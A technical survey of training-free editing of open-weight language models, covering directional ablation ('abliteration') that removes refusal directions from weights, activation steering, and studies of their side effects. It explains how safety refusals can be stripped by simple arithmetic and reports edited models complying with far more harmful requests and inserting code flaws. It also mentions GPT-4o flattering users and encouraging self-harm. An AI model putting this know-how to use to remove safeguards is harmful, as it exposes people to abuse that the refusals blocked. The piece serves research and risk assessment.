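# Open-source tools for training-free weight editing and the security of deployed models

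## Model weights, activations and who can change them

Training-free weight editing means changing a trained language model by calculation or by hand, without training it further. A language model is a program that takes in text and predicts how it continues. Its weights are the stored numbers that determine how it turns input into output. Developers normally set these numbers by training, which is expensive. The larger of the two models in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) took 2.1 million hours of processor time to train. Changing a finished model can be much cheaper, often requiring only free software and a single graphics card. Researchers make such changes to study how models work and to adjust their behaviour. The same techniques can remove behaviour that a developer trained in for safety, so it matters who has access to the weights and what else protects the model.

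### From text to activations

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design that processes text in a stack of similar layers. For example, the smaller OpenAI model, gpt-oss-20b, first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of 201,088. For each token, it looks up a row of 2,880 numbers in a table of weights, which stays the same for every text. The rows it copies out for a particular text are its first activations, the temporary numbers that a model computes while it processes a text.

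These activations then pass through 24 layers, each with two parts. The attention part moves information between tokens, so that the numbers at the word "bank" come to depend on whether "river" stood earlier in the sentence. The feed-forward part works on each token separately. Neither part replaces the 2,880 numbers. Each multiplies them by matrices of weights, computes something from the result, and adds 2,880 new numbers to the old ones. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream. With x₀ for the row from the table, and a and m for what the attention and feed-forward parts add, the stream after the last layer is

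x₀ + a₁ + m₁ + a₂ + m₂ + … + a₂₄ + m₂₄

A second table of weights turns that sum into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The program uses the scores to pick a token, appends it to the text and starts again.

The stream does no processing of its own, and whatever a layer adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it. A component can therefore influence any later component, even one in a distant layer, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out.

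Suppose the stream held three numbers instead of 2,880, and was (2, 0, 1) for some token. The feed-forward part consists of many small units called neurons. Each has its own column of weights, which *From Detection to Refusal* (2026) describes as the vector that the neuron writes into the stream. A neuron with the column (0, 1, −1) and an activation of 3 adds (0, 3, −3), which changes the stream to (2, 3, −2). Someone can remove that contribution by overwriting the column with zeros. This edits the weights, so the neuron adds nothing on any text, and the change stays in the file. Alternatively, they can leave the file unchanged and subtract (0, 3, −3) from the stream while the model runs. The result is the same for this token, but on another text the neuron's activation might be 1, and the same subtraction would remove too much.

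Elhage and colleagues developed this account using toy models with at most two layers and no feed-forward parts, and they left out the rescaling step that real models apply before each part. The sum describes most large models well enough, but it does not explain what any given component does. A few recent models also depart from it. Moonshot AI's model card *Kimi K3*, for a Chinese open-weight model with 93 layers, lists a feature called Attention Residuals. According to *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026), a plain sum grows with depth and each layer's share of it shrinks, so the Kimi team replaced it with a weighted mix of earlier outputs. Editing methods that assume a plain sum may need some adapting for such models.

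### Training, editing and intervening at run time

Training is the ordinary way to change a model. A training program runs the model on examples, measures how far its predictions are from the target text, calculates which small change to each weight would reduce the error (the gradient), makes those changes, and repeats. Fine-tuning is the same process applied to a model that has already finished its main training, usually with far fewer examples. It requires the weights, a set of examples, and much more memory than running the model, because the program has to store gradients and other data for every weight it trains.

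*LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced a way to fine-tune a model with less memory and storage. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on beside them. A layer that multiplied its input by a matrix W₀ now multiplies it by W₀ + BA, where B is a tall, narrow matrix and A is a short, wide one. In GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters (weights), a single 12,288 by 12,288 matrix holds 151 million numbers. If B is four columns wide and A is four rows high, the two together hold about 98,000. Training memory for GPT-3 fell from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes, and the add-on took up about 35 megabytes, compared with 350 gigabytes for a full copy of the model. LoRA matched or beat the quality of full fine-tuning on most of the tests that Hu and colleagues ran. After training, anyone with the files can permanently add BA to W₀, and the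 merged model runs exactly as fast as the original.

A training-free edit changes a model's weights without the loop of examples and gradients. The editor opens the weight files, computes new values for some of the matrices and saves them. The computation can be as simple as shrinking a column or adding the difference between the weights of two related models. Often the editor first runs the model on contrasting texts, such as formal and casual letters, and compares the activations to look for a direction, a fixed pattern across many activations that tracks one trait or concept. The editor must be able to read and write the weight files.

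Changing a model's activations leaves its files untouched, but the person doing it must control the program that runs the model, because the change happens between layers. The effect lasts only while the added code is running. Balasubramanian, Lin and colleagues (2026) built one such method, UNLOCK, which derives a direction from one pair of models and adds it to the activations of another model, using a small set of unlabelled prompts and no training.

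Balasubramanian and colleagues also distinguish latent abilities from absent ones. A model already has its latent abilities, and prompting or steering (adding a direction to its activations at run time) can bring them out. Absent abilities, by their definition, take explicit training to acquire. This distinction helps in judging any training-free change, because a surprising new behaviour may already have been latent in the model.

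### Refusal training and external safeguards

Developers protect their models in two places, one of which is the weights. Refusal training teaches a model to decline certain requests. OpenAI gave both gpt-oss models this training after their main training, and the resulting behavior is stored in the same weights as everything else the models learned, not in a separate file. Anyone who downloads a model gets its refusals and can change them by fine-tuning or editing the weights, like anything else the model learned.

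External safeguards are programs and procedures separate from the model, such as input and output filters, monitoring for patterns of abuse, and checks on who holds an account. They work only where someone runs them. A developer can publish a filter with the model's weights, but Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) observe in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that a user can trivially disable it.

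Neither the safeguards in a model's weights nor those outside them are strong enough alone. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes how developers combine safeguards in training, deployment and monitoring so that one failure does less damage. It also reports tests in which sophisticated attackers, given ten attempts, got past safeguards about half the time. When a developer releases weights for download, only the safeguards in the weights go with them. OpenAI warns that businesses using gpt-oss will in some contexts have to add their own safeguards to match those in its service.

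Determined users could fine-tune gpt-oss-120b to remove its refusals, so OpenAI tested the effect of such training before releasing the model. Its staff used the company's own training methods to train internal versions for harmful biological and cyber tasks, and its safety advisers concluded that even these versions stayed below the company's "High" capability threshold. For an open release, this test is more informative than counting the untouched model's refusals. The result covers only this model and the methods OpenAI tried, so a more capable model might not pass.

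Refusals can also disappear by accident. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint work of the social enterprise Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, that fine-tuning on common, harmless data can erode a model's safety training. A company that fine-tunes a downloaded model on its own invoices therefore has good reason to check afterwards that the model still refuses harmful requests.

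### What users of open-weight and closed models can touch

Tse and colleagues define an open-weight model as one whose parameters the public can download. People often call such models open source, although most come without the training data and training code. A closed model stays on the developer's machines. According to *Guardrails Under Test*, from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, others can reach it only through the developer's own chatbot or API (a connection through which other programs send requests).

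| | Running an open-weight model oneself | Using a closed model |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Copy, read and edit them | No access |
| Activations | Read and change them at run time | No access |
| Fine-tuning | Any data, any method | Only where the developer offers it as a service |
| Filters and monitoring | Add them or leave them out | The developer decides |
| Updates and withdrawal | Existing copies keep working | The developer can change or withdraw the model |

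The fine-tuning row is the one where closed models are more open to change than they look, because some developers let customers submit examples and then run the training for them. This changes the weights without giving the customer access to them. Casper and colleagues note that several published attacks on safety training used such services. The developer can still inspect the examples and refuse the job.

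Open weights are also less useful to users who do not run the model themselves. Many people use open-weight models through a hosting company, which holds the weights and controls any filters. Unless the company offers more, these users have no more access to the model than customers of a closed model do.

The difference between open and closed models is hardest to repair when a developer needs to withdraw one. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and restored an earlier version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month, which OpenAI cannot reliably recall. A developer can release a closed model's weights later but cannot take them back once they are public. Fixes to an open-weight model reach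 only the users who choose to install them.

The same lack of central control is also why people want open weights. Some research on the inner workings of models requires parameters and activations that an API does not supply. Open weights also let organisations keep sensitive data on their own premises, and let security teams run and adapt a model without depending on a handful of suppliers. Tse and colleagues list all of these benefits, and cite the 2026 International AI Safety Report for the view that the benefits may outweigh the added risk.

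### How much hardware it takes

Permission to change a model is worth little without a machine that can hold it. The memory that the weights occupy follows from a simple formula:

memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Sixteen bits per weight is a common format. Quantization, which means storing each weight with fewer bits, shrinks the file in proportion.

| Parameters | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits |
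|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 3 GB | 1.5 GB | 0.75 GB |
| 7 billion | 14 GB | 7 GB | 3.5 GB |
| 117 billion | 234 GB | 117 GB | 58.5 GB |
| 2.8 trillion | 5,600 GB | 2,800 GB | 1,400 GB |

Real files are close to these figures. In gpt-oss-20b, 19.1 billion of the 20.9 billion parameters take 4.25 bits each, or 10.2 GB in total. The other 1.8 billion, counted at 16 bits each, add 3.6 GB. The sum is 13.8 GB, or 12.8 GiB (a GiB is slightly larger than a GB), which matches the file size in OpenAI's model card. The model runs on machines with 16 GB of memory, and the larger gpt-oss-120b fits on a single 80 GB processor.

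Both are mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many parallel sub-networks. The larger one uses 5.1 billion of its 117 billion parameters per token. That saves computing time but not much memory, since the next token may need different sub-networks.

In *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs*, Yang and Armour (2026) ran 86 open-weight models of 0.8 to 400 billion parameters on six kinds of hardware, which gives a good idea of what current machines can hold. The smallest was a desktop graphics card with 32 GB, enough for about 14 billion parameters at 16 bits with a little room left for the working memory that grows with the length of the text. A desktop computer with 128 GB held models of up to 96 GB, and the largest models ran on a server with eight processors and 640 GB in total. Reducing the precision to 8 bits did not measurably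 change the models' overall scores and saved about a quarter of the energy.

The largest open-weight models no longer fit on that server. Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026, and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) gives its size as 2.8 trillion parameters, with about 104 billion in use at a time. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, has the same number of parameters and comes in a 4-bit format. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, put the download at 1.56 terabytes, which would take three of the eight-processor servers just to hold. Few individuals own such machines, but cloud companies rent them by the hour.

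Training a model takes more memory than running it. In the GPT-3 figures, full fine-tuning took about 3.4 times the memory of the weights alone, while LoRA took roughly the same memory as the weights. At the same ratios, a 7-billion-parameter model would need 48 GB for full fine-tuning and somewhat over 14 GB for LoRA, which a good desktop graphics card can provide. A training-free edit needs about as much memory as running the model, or less.

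Tse and colleagues think that, for the largest models, the compute and expertise required confine the risk of misuse mainly to well-resourced actors. This fairly describes who can modify these models today, but once one group uploads a modified model, anyone else who wants to use it needs only a machine, owned or rented, that can run it.

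## Directional ablation and the 2024 finding about refusals

Many training-free edits rely on the fact that a trait such as formality often corresponds to a direction in a language model's activations. Anyone who knows the direction can remove it with simple arithmetic. In 2024, researchers found that refusal works in much the same way. Later studies have complicated that account and measured what else changes in a model when its refusals are removed.

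### Traits as directions

The 2,880 numbers that gpt-oss-20b holds for a token can be pictured as a point in a space with 2,880 axes. A trait can correspond to a direction, which is an arrow in that space, and how far the point lies along the arrow measures how strongly the trait is present. The claim that models encode high-level concepts this way is called the linear representation hypothesis, and the survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) reviews attempts to prove and explain it. The hypothesis holds only approximately. Another survey, *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025), lists space, time and truth among the concepts that researchers have read from activations with simple linear formulas, but notes that some representations are not fully linear.

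Formality is a good harmless example because researchers have looked for it directly. In *A Universal Vibe?*, Kialy, Shtarkberg and Klein (2026) studied Google's open-weight model Gemma-2-9B-IT with English, Hebrew and Russian sentences. They chose words with both a literal and a slang sense, such as "fire" and "sick", so that the word alone did not show which sense was meant. Using a tool that splits activations into 131,072 simpler patterns, they listed the 100 patterns that slang activated most selectively in each language. At the deeper of two layers, ten patterns appeared on all three lists. When they shuffled the labels 10,000 times, the average overlap was below one and the largest was seven. Adding the shared patterns to the model's activations shifted the formality of its output in all three languages and in six others not used in the search, including Japanese and Amharic.

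However, most of the patterns were not shared, and 210 at the same layer appeared on only one language's list. "The formality direction" is therefore a simplification, but it is useful because moving along it has the expected effect.

### Removing a direction by arithmetic

Suppose the residual stream held just two numbers per token, and formality corresponded to the direction r = (0.6, 0.8). This arrow has length 1, since 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, which keeps the formulas short. Take a token whose activation is h = (2, 1). Its component along r, the amount of formality in it, is

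r · h = 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2

The part of h that lies along r is twice r, or (1.2, 1.6). Subtracting that part gives

h − (r · h) r = (2, 1) − (1.2, 1.6) = (0.8, −0.6)

The result has no formality left, because 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0. This subtraction is called directional ablation. Unlike subtracting a fixed vector, it removes exactly as much formality as each token contains. A casual text with a component of −2 would also end up at zero, so the edit stops the model from using this direction to distinguish formal from casual text, but does not make the model casual.

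The same step can be written as a matrix. With I for the identity matrix, which leaves every vector as it is, h − (r · h) r equals (I − rrᵀ) h, and here

I − rrᵀ = [0.64, −0.48; −0.48, 0.36]

where the semicolon separates the two rows. Multiplying (2, 1) by this matrix again gives (0.8, −0.6).

Applying the matrix I − rrᵀ to the weights instead of the activations makes the removal permanent. If part of the model takes an input x and adds Wx to the stream, ablation at run time changes what it adds to (I − rrᵀ)(Wx). Matrix multiplication is associative, so this equals ((I − rrᵀ)W)x. Saving W′ = (I − rrᵀ)W in place of W therefore gives the same result for every input without any extra code.

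For example, let W = [2, 0; 0, 1] and x = (1, 1), so that Wx = (2, 1). The edited matrix is W′ = [1.28, −0.48; −0.96, 0.36], which turns (1, 1) into (0.8, −0.6) and (3, 1) into (3.36, −2.52). Each column of W′ is a multiple of (0.8, −0.6), so no input can produce a component along r, the formality direction. The stream is the sum of what the parts add, so it has no component along r if none of them adds one. The edit removes one dimension of possible outputs, which leaves a single line in two dimensions but 2,879 dimensions out of 2,880. Nobody can undo the edit from the edited file alone, because I − rrᵀ has no inverse and the lost component could have had any value.

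The arithmetic also explains how deleting one trait can disturb another. A model can store more concepts than it has numbers per token, but then their directions cannot all be at right angles. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) illustrates this with overlapping directions for "cat" and "happy", which suitable formulas can still tell apart perfectly. Suppose politeness had the direction (1, 0), which overlaps with r by 0.6. Removing r turns it into (0.64, −0.48). A later part of the model that measures politeness along (1, 0) then gets 0.64 instead of 1, while a part that measures it along (0.8, −0.6) gets 0.8 both before and after. The side effects therefore depend on how the rest of the model uses the stream, which is hard to predict and differs between models.

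### What Arditi and colleagues found

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) tested 13 popular open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters and found in each a single direction that largely governed refusal. The models mostly stopped refusing harmful requests when this direction was removed, and refused even harmless ones when it was added. One model, for example, declined to explain the benefits of yoga. Removal worked both at run time and as a permanent edit of the weights, without further training.

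The two experiments support each other. Adding the direction produces refusals, so removing it probably doesn't stop them merely by damaging the model. It was also surprising that a single direction affected refusals on many subjects in each of 13 models from several developers. Arditi and colleagues cautioned that their result might not extend to models they had not tested, including larger and closed ones.

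The permanent edit soon acquired the popular name abliteration, and modified models made with it now circulate widely.

### Several directions, and a separate signal for harm

Switching a behaviour off by ablating a direction shows that the direction controls the behaviour, but not what the direction represents or whether other directions would also work. Researchers have since revised the 2024 account on both points.

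Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families and found many directions that control refusal. Some form a cone, meaning that if b₁ and b₂ are two such directions, any mixture λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ also controls refusal, provided the weights are nonnegative and not both zero. The largest cones they found had five dimensions. They also looked for independent directions, where removing either one leaves the model's use of the other unaffected. This is a stricter requirement than being at right angles, because later layers can carry a change in one direction over into another. Several directions met it. A developer who protected one refusal direction could therefore leave others that an attacker could use.

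Refusals also differ by kind. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) compared 11 sets of requests that models decline or should decline, including hate speech, questions with missing information, requests for something the model cannot do, and harmless requests that sound dangerous. Each set had its own direction. The similarity between two directions was usually 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means at right angles. Yet adding any of the directions had nearly the same effect, making the model refuse more harmful and harmless requests alike. The form of the refusal varied by direction, such as citing a policy or asking for missing details.

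Removal was more selective. After Joad and colleagues removed the direction for safety refusals, those refusals largely disappeared, but the models still declined roughly 30 to 50 per cent of the incomplete, unclear or impossible requests. The 2024 finding therefore accurately describes how easily one can control safety refusals, but it is too simple to explain everything that happens inside a model when it declines.

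In 2025, Zhao, Huang and colleagues showed in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* that the refusal direction is distinct from the model's representation of harm. They compared activations at two places in the prompt. At the last token of the user's request, activations clustered by whether the request was harmful, even when the model went on to give the wrong response. At the last token of the whole prompt, after the markers that chat software adds, they clustered by whether the model would refuse.

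To test the difference, Zhao and colleagues then took harmless requests and appended a question asking whether the request could cause harm. Pushing the model's activations along the harmfulness direction changed its answer from "No" to "Certainly". Pushing them along the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No", although the same push makes a model refuse. The harmfulness signal also remained after fine-tuning that trained models to accept harmful requests, and Zhao and colleagues propose using it as a built-in filter. *HARC* (2026) found the same separation in five model families. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two directions diverged most in the late layers.

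### How shallow refusal training is

These results suggest that refusal training adds a fairly thin control to a model that already distinguishes harmful from harmless requests. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, tested this on OLMo-3-7B, whose developer publishes copies from many stages of training. The directions that track moral content formed early. After 1,000 training steps, their similarity to their form at the end of the main training was already 0.87, and it later rose to 0.999. Fine-tuning then rotated them by about 40 degrees but left them otherwise intact. By contrast, the closest match to the refusal direction before refusal training had a similarity of only 0.155 to the finished direction, about twice the level expected by chance.

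Removing the refusal direction from this model reduced its refusals from 25 per cent of test requests to none, while its moral judgement score changed by only 0.02. Reblitz-Richardson also swapped parts of the activations between matched requests to see which parts affected refusal. About three-quarters of what drove refusal lay outside the moral directions, and refusal depended mainly on a narrow signal of harm.

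That last test covered one model and 42 pairs of requests, and comparisons with other models gave less uniform results. Refusal in Llama-3.1-8B appeared to draw on broad moral content. In gpt-oss-20b, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, the reasoning could change the decision in either direction. It is still unclear whether refusals would be harder to remove if they depended on more of what a model understands.

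Refusal training can also be shallow in that it mainly affects the first few tokens of a response, as *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) found in Gemma and Llama-2 models. If a response begins without a refusal, the training does much less to stop what follows. This is partly a result of how developers usually train models. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) changed the order of training examples and made the suppression of unsafe text between tokens 20 and 100 about 2.7 times as strong, though this does not show that the effect would survive an edit to the weights.

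A shallow safeguard can still work well against people who only type prompts, but it does little to stop a user who is prepared to edit an open-weight model.

### What the edit costs

Removing a model's refusals seems to have little effect on most standard tests. *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (2026) reports the results of removing refusals from a model intended for legal work, where case files describe violent and sexual offences. Scores for general knowledge, common sense and following instructions changed by at most one point. The original model sometimes left out crucial details of an offence. After the edit, the share of summaries flagged as sanitised fell from 12.3 to 3.7 per cent, and refusals of harmless requests fell to zero. But the edit also made the model much less safe, raising its compliance with harmful requests on a standard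 test from 14.5 to 55.5 per cent.

TruthfulQA, which asks questions that invite popular misconceptions, is the usual exception. The court model lost 7.1 points on it. In seven models that Wollschläger and colleagues edited with the standard kind of refusal direction, scores fell by 3.0 to 8.3 points. Directions they had chosen to limit side effects lowered scores by 1.8 to 4.4 points, so some of the loss comes from removing more than necessary. Editing can also lower maths scores. In *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods*, Young (2025) measured changes in school-maths scores from +1.51 to −18.81 points, depending on the model and the editing method.

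Test scores can also stay level while a model's predictions change. In *Willing but Unable*, Carleo, Liguori and colleagues (2026) edited three models that write code and measured the KL divergence between each edited model and its original. The divergence ranged from 1.39 to 1.57, where zero would mean identical predictions. At least 93 per cent of the responses still contained valid code. Carleo and colleagues count both results as evidence that the models kept their abilities, but the divergence is far enough from zero to raise the question of what changed.

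### 21,600 decisions about Warsaw shares

Fafuła (2026), in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, looked for such changes in a task unrelated to refusal. Fafuła, an independent researcher, runs a simulated investment fund in which several AI models analyse shares on the Warsaw Stock Exchange. For the July 2026 study, Fafuła saved the analysts' reports and the debate about each share, and gave the same material to four models. Each model had to act as research director, predict whether the share would rise or fall, state its confidence, and criticise its own decision in one sentence.

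Two of the models were official releases, Google's Gemma-4-26B and Alibaba's Qwen3-30B. The other two were edited versions of these, from which a single outside publisher had removed the refusals. The test covered 60 shares over 18 weeks, with five attempts at each decision, for a total of 5,400 decisions per model and 21,600 overall. Weekly share movements are close to random, so a steady difference between two models reflects an inclination rather than a difference in skill. The original models never refused the task, so the edit had no refusals to remove on it.

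As side effects, the edited models in both families predicted a rise more often and wrote longer self-criticism, with fewer words of doubt and more concessions such as "although". Stated confidence rose in one family and fell in the other.

| Edited model compared with its original | Gemma (95% interval) | Qwen (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions of a rise, percentage points | +12.2 (8.5 to 16.0) | +7.4 (5.0 to 9.7) |
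| Length of self-criticism, words | +4.0 (3.8 to 4.2) | +7.4 (7.1 to 7.7) |
| Words of doubt per 100 words | −0.95 (−1.11 to −0.80) | −2.17 (−2.25 to −2.09) |
| Concessions per 100 words | +1.39 (1.31 to 1.48) | +1.00 (0.88 to 1.12) |
| Stated confidence, scale of 0 to 1 | −0.008 (−0.010 to −0.006) | +0.109 (0.097 to 0.120) |

The Warsaw market's rise during the test does not explain the optimism, because both versions of each model were tested on the same market and the gap also appeared in falling weeks, at 9.0 points for Gemma and 10.3 for Qwen. All four versions returned correctly formatted answers every time, so the edit had not simply broken the models. The edited Gemma was somewhat vaguer about what would change its prediction, naming a specific price or level in 85 per cent of cases, down from 95, while Qwen showed no such decline. No version beat buying the shares and holding them.

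Changes in stated doubt did not carry over into decisions. When the models repeated a decision, 91 to 95 per cent of their answers agreed, whether or not they had been edited. The edited Gemma reported slightly less confidence than the original but was just as consistent. After such an edit, stated confidence could therefore mislead a business that uses it to decide when a person should check a model's work.

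The optimism result is the most reliable of the three because Fafuła registered that prediction before collecting the data. The other two effects came from exploratory analysis, and Fafuła finalized the list of doubt words only after the run. A registered prediction about very low confidence failed because almost no answers from any model fell in that range. Fafuła found that an earlier pilot had compared models compressed in different ways, and that the first run of the edited Gemma had used an outdated prompt-formatting file. Fafuła set the pilot aside and repeated the Gemma run. Both faults had produced convincing but false differences, so users who compare a modified model with its original need to check the files that accompany the weights as well as the weights themselves.

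Fafuła argues that the edited models were not just speaking more freely, because that should have shifted confidence the same way in both families. The reversal does count against a simple version of that explanation, and it fits the arithmetic of overlapping directions, in which the same deletion can affect two models differently. But the study did not include an edit of similar size along an unrelated direction, so it is unclear whether removing refusals in particular caused the shifts or whether any edit of that size would have. The study also covers only one publisher's edits, one task and one language, Polish. It is good evidence that an edited model can make different decisions on unrelated work, but not that every edited model will be more optimistic.

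### Why fewer refusals do not mean more knowledge

Directional ablation adds no new facts or skills to a model. The edit uses only the existing weights and a direction already in the model, and it removes that direction from the weights. The edited model can seem to know more because it answers more questions, and it can show abilities that refusals had hidden.

Carleo and colleagues tested this with a task where willingness and ability are easy to confuse. They asked three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder to rewrite 70 safe programs to include a well-known database flaw, which would give developers of security software examples to train on. They ran each test three times. Automatic checkers searched the results for the flaw, and two of the researchers reviewed everything the checkers flagged. The table gives the results for the 20 longer programs.

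| Model size | Original: refused | Original: succeeded | Edited: succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 0% | 31.7% | 25.0% |
| 7 billion | 73.3% | 21.7% | 90.0% |
| 14 billion | 100% | 0% | 88.3% |

The original 14-billion-parameter model never succeeded at the task, but the edit showed that it had the ability. The 7-billion-parameter model had already succeeded in about 81 per cent of the cases it did not refuse, so the edit mostly extended an existing ability to the programs it had refused. The smallest model had refused nothing, and the edit did not improve its results. It often copied the safe program and added a comment, or changed the wrong part of the code. On the 50 shorter programs, its success rate was 50 per cent before the edit and 48 per cent after it.

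The study covers one family of models and one simple flaw, so the percentages would differ elsewhere. Its distinction between refusal and ability still matters for judging risk. Without refusals, a weak model will attempt any request but still lack the skill to complete many of them. The same edit to a model with strong hacking skills, such as GLM-5.3, makes those skills available to its users. A developer can't distinguish these cases before release by counting refusals.

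## Activation steering, from Golden Gate Claude to open models

In May 2024 Anthropic offered the public a version of its Claude 3 Sonnet model that brought up the Golden Gate Bridge in almost every conversation. The company had amplified one pattern in the model's activations as it ran, a form of activation steering, without retraining the model or editing its weights. Steering strengthens a direction in the activations, whereas directional ablation removes it. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can use steering as a convenient way to adjust the model's style or study how it works, although it is harder to control than the demonstration suggested.

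### Golden Gate Claude

Anthropic's researchers found the pattern, which they call a feature, with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network of the kind that Kialy and colleagues used to look for formality. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained theirs on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet. The largest version had about 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token. It approximates an activation x as

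x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

where b is a constant, each d is the direction of one feature, and each f is how strongly that feature is active, which is zero for nearly all of them.

One feature was most active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. It responded to the bridge in several languages and in pictures, although the autoencoder was trained only on text. To test whether the feature affected the model's behaviour, the researchers held it at a fixed value regardless of the text. Raising a feature from f to c adds (c − f)d to the stream. *Scaling Monosemanticity* reports that the model began to describe itself as the bridge when the feature was held at ten times its normal maximum.

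The public version was online for 24 hours. According to Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*, if a user asked how to spend $10, the model would recommend driving across the bridge and paying the toll. Asked for a love story, it wrote about a car longing to cross the bridge on a foggy day. When Willison (2024), in *Golden Gate Claude*, asked for names for a pet pelican, the model first suggested "Golden Gate".

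The feature's name is only approximate. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that when the feature is active, the text usually has nothing to do with the bridge. Templeton and colleagues also found that weaker activity was less specific and extended to other bridges and landmarks. The name fits well at the extreme strength used in the demonstration, but it may be a poor guide to what a small adjustment would do.

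Only Anthropic could have made this version, because Claude 3 Sonnet is a closed model and outsiders could not record or change its activations. Users could switch to the altered model by clicking a logo on Claude's website, but they could not choose another feature or change the steering strength.

### How steering works

The simplest way to find a direction needs no autoencoder. Suppose someone wants a model to write in a warmer tone. They collect pairs of messages that say the same thing, one warmly and one curtly, run the model on each message, and record the activations at one layer, usually near the middle. If an activation had only two numbers, three pairs might give these results:

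| Pair | Warm | Curt | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 1) | (1, 0) | (2, 1) |
| 2 | (2, 2) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| 3 | (4, 3) | (1, 2) | (3, 1) |

The average difference is v = (2, 1). Averaging cancels much of what is peculiar to one pair, such as its subject. While the model writes a new reply, a small piece of added code changes the activation h at that layer to

h′ = h + a v

where a is the strength. A negative a makes the reply curter. The product v · h gives a rough measure of warmth, which averages 8 for the warm messages and 3 for the curt ones. For a token with h = (1, 2), different strengths have these effects:

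| Strength a | h′ | Warmth, v · h′ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 2) | 4 |
| 0.1 | (1.2, 2.1) | 4.5 |
| 1 | (3, 3) | 9 |
| 10 | (21, 12) | 54 |

At a strength of 0.1, the change is probably too small to affect which words the model picks. At 1, the token is slightly warmer than a typical warm message. At 10, it is nearly seven times as warm, and the later layers receive values unlike any in training. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) gives this as one likely reason why strongly steered text becomes incoherent. The right strength can also vary between prompts, because steering adds the same vector whether or not the token is already warm.

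In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours, including personality traits, writing styles and imitations of public figures, at strengths from 1 to 20. The target behaviour typically peaked at a low or moderate strength and then faded. Coherence and relevance to the question fell throughout this range, to nearly zero at the highest strengths, so choosing a strength means deciding how much quality to give up.

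### Early work on open models

Braun's thesis traces the method to work in 2022 that used gradient descent, the standard way to train models, to find vectors that changed the style of GPT-2's output. In 2023 Turner and colleagues introduced activation addition, which doesn't require that search. They took the difference between the model's activations for a single pair of texts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and added it to the model's activations to shift the sentiment of its output.

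Contrastive activation addition, which Panickssery and colleagues published in 2024, finds a steering direction by averaging activation differences over hundreds of prompt pairs. Each pair typically consists of the same multiple-choice question with two different answers filled in, and the activations are compared at the answers. One question used to find a direction for impatience offers $10 now or $100 after a week. The method changed seven behaviours in Llama 2 chat models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, both in multiple-choice tests and in free text. At moderate strength, it lowered scores on a general knowledge test by only a couple of percentage points, but at large strengths it made the writing worse.

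These were average effects. When Tan and colleagues tested the method question by question, also in 2024, they found that steering moved the model away from the intended answer on a substantial share of questions. Some of this came from the models' tendency to favour a particular answer, such as "A" or "Yes", whatever the question.

### How reliable it is

To find the cause of this variation, Braun tested steering in Llama 2 7B on 36 sets of multiple-choice questions, using 250 questions to build each direction and 500 others to test it. Steering was more reliable when the differences from individual pairs pointed in similar directions. In the tone example, all three do. A fourth pair with the difference (−1, 2) would be at right angles to v, so steering along v would reproduce it poorly. Braun concludes that steering fails where a single direction does not describe the behaviour well. Rewording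 the prompts used to build the direction made little difference to overall performance.

How well steering works also depends on the kind of behaviour. Bas and Novak compared steering with telling the model in a prompt how to behave, and had another model score the results from 0 to 100. For personality traits, steering scored 90.8 and prompting 87.9. For public figures such as Marie Curie, steering scored 51.4 and prompting 89.1, probably because such imitations need specific facts as well as a general tendency. Across all trials, steered replies averaged 44.0 for relevance and 49.3 for coherence, while replies from two prompted models averaged 78.6 and 82.4 for relevance and about 88 for coherence.

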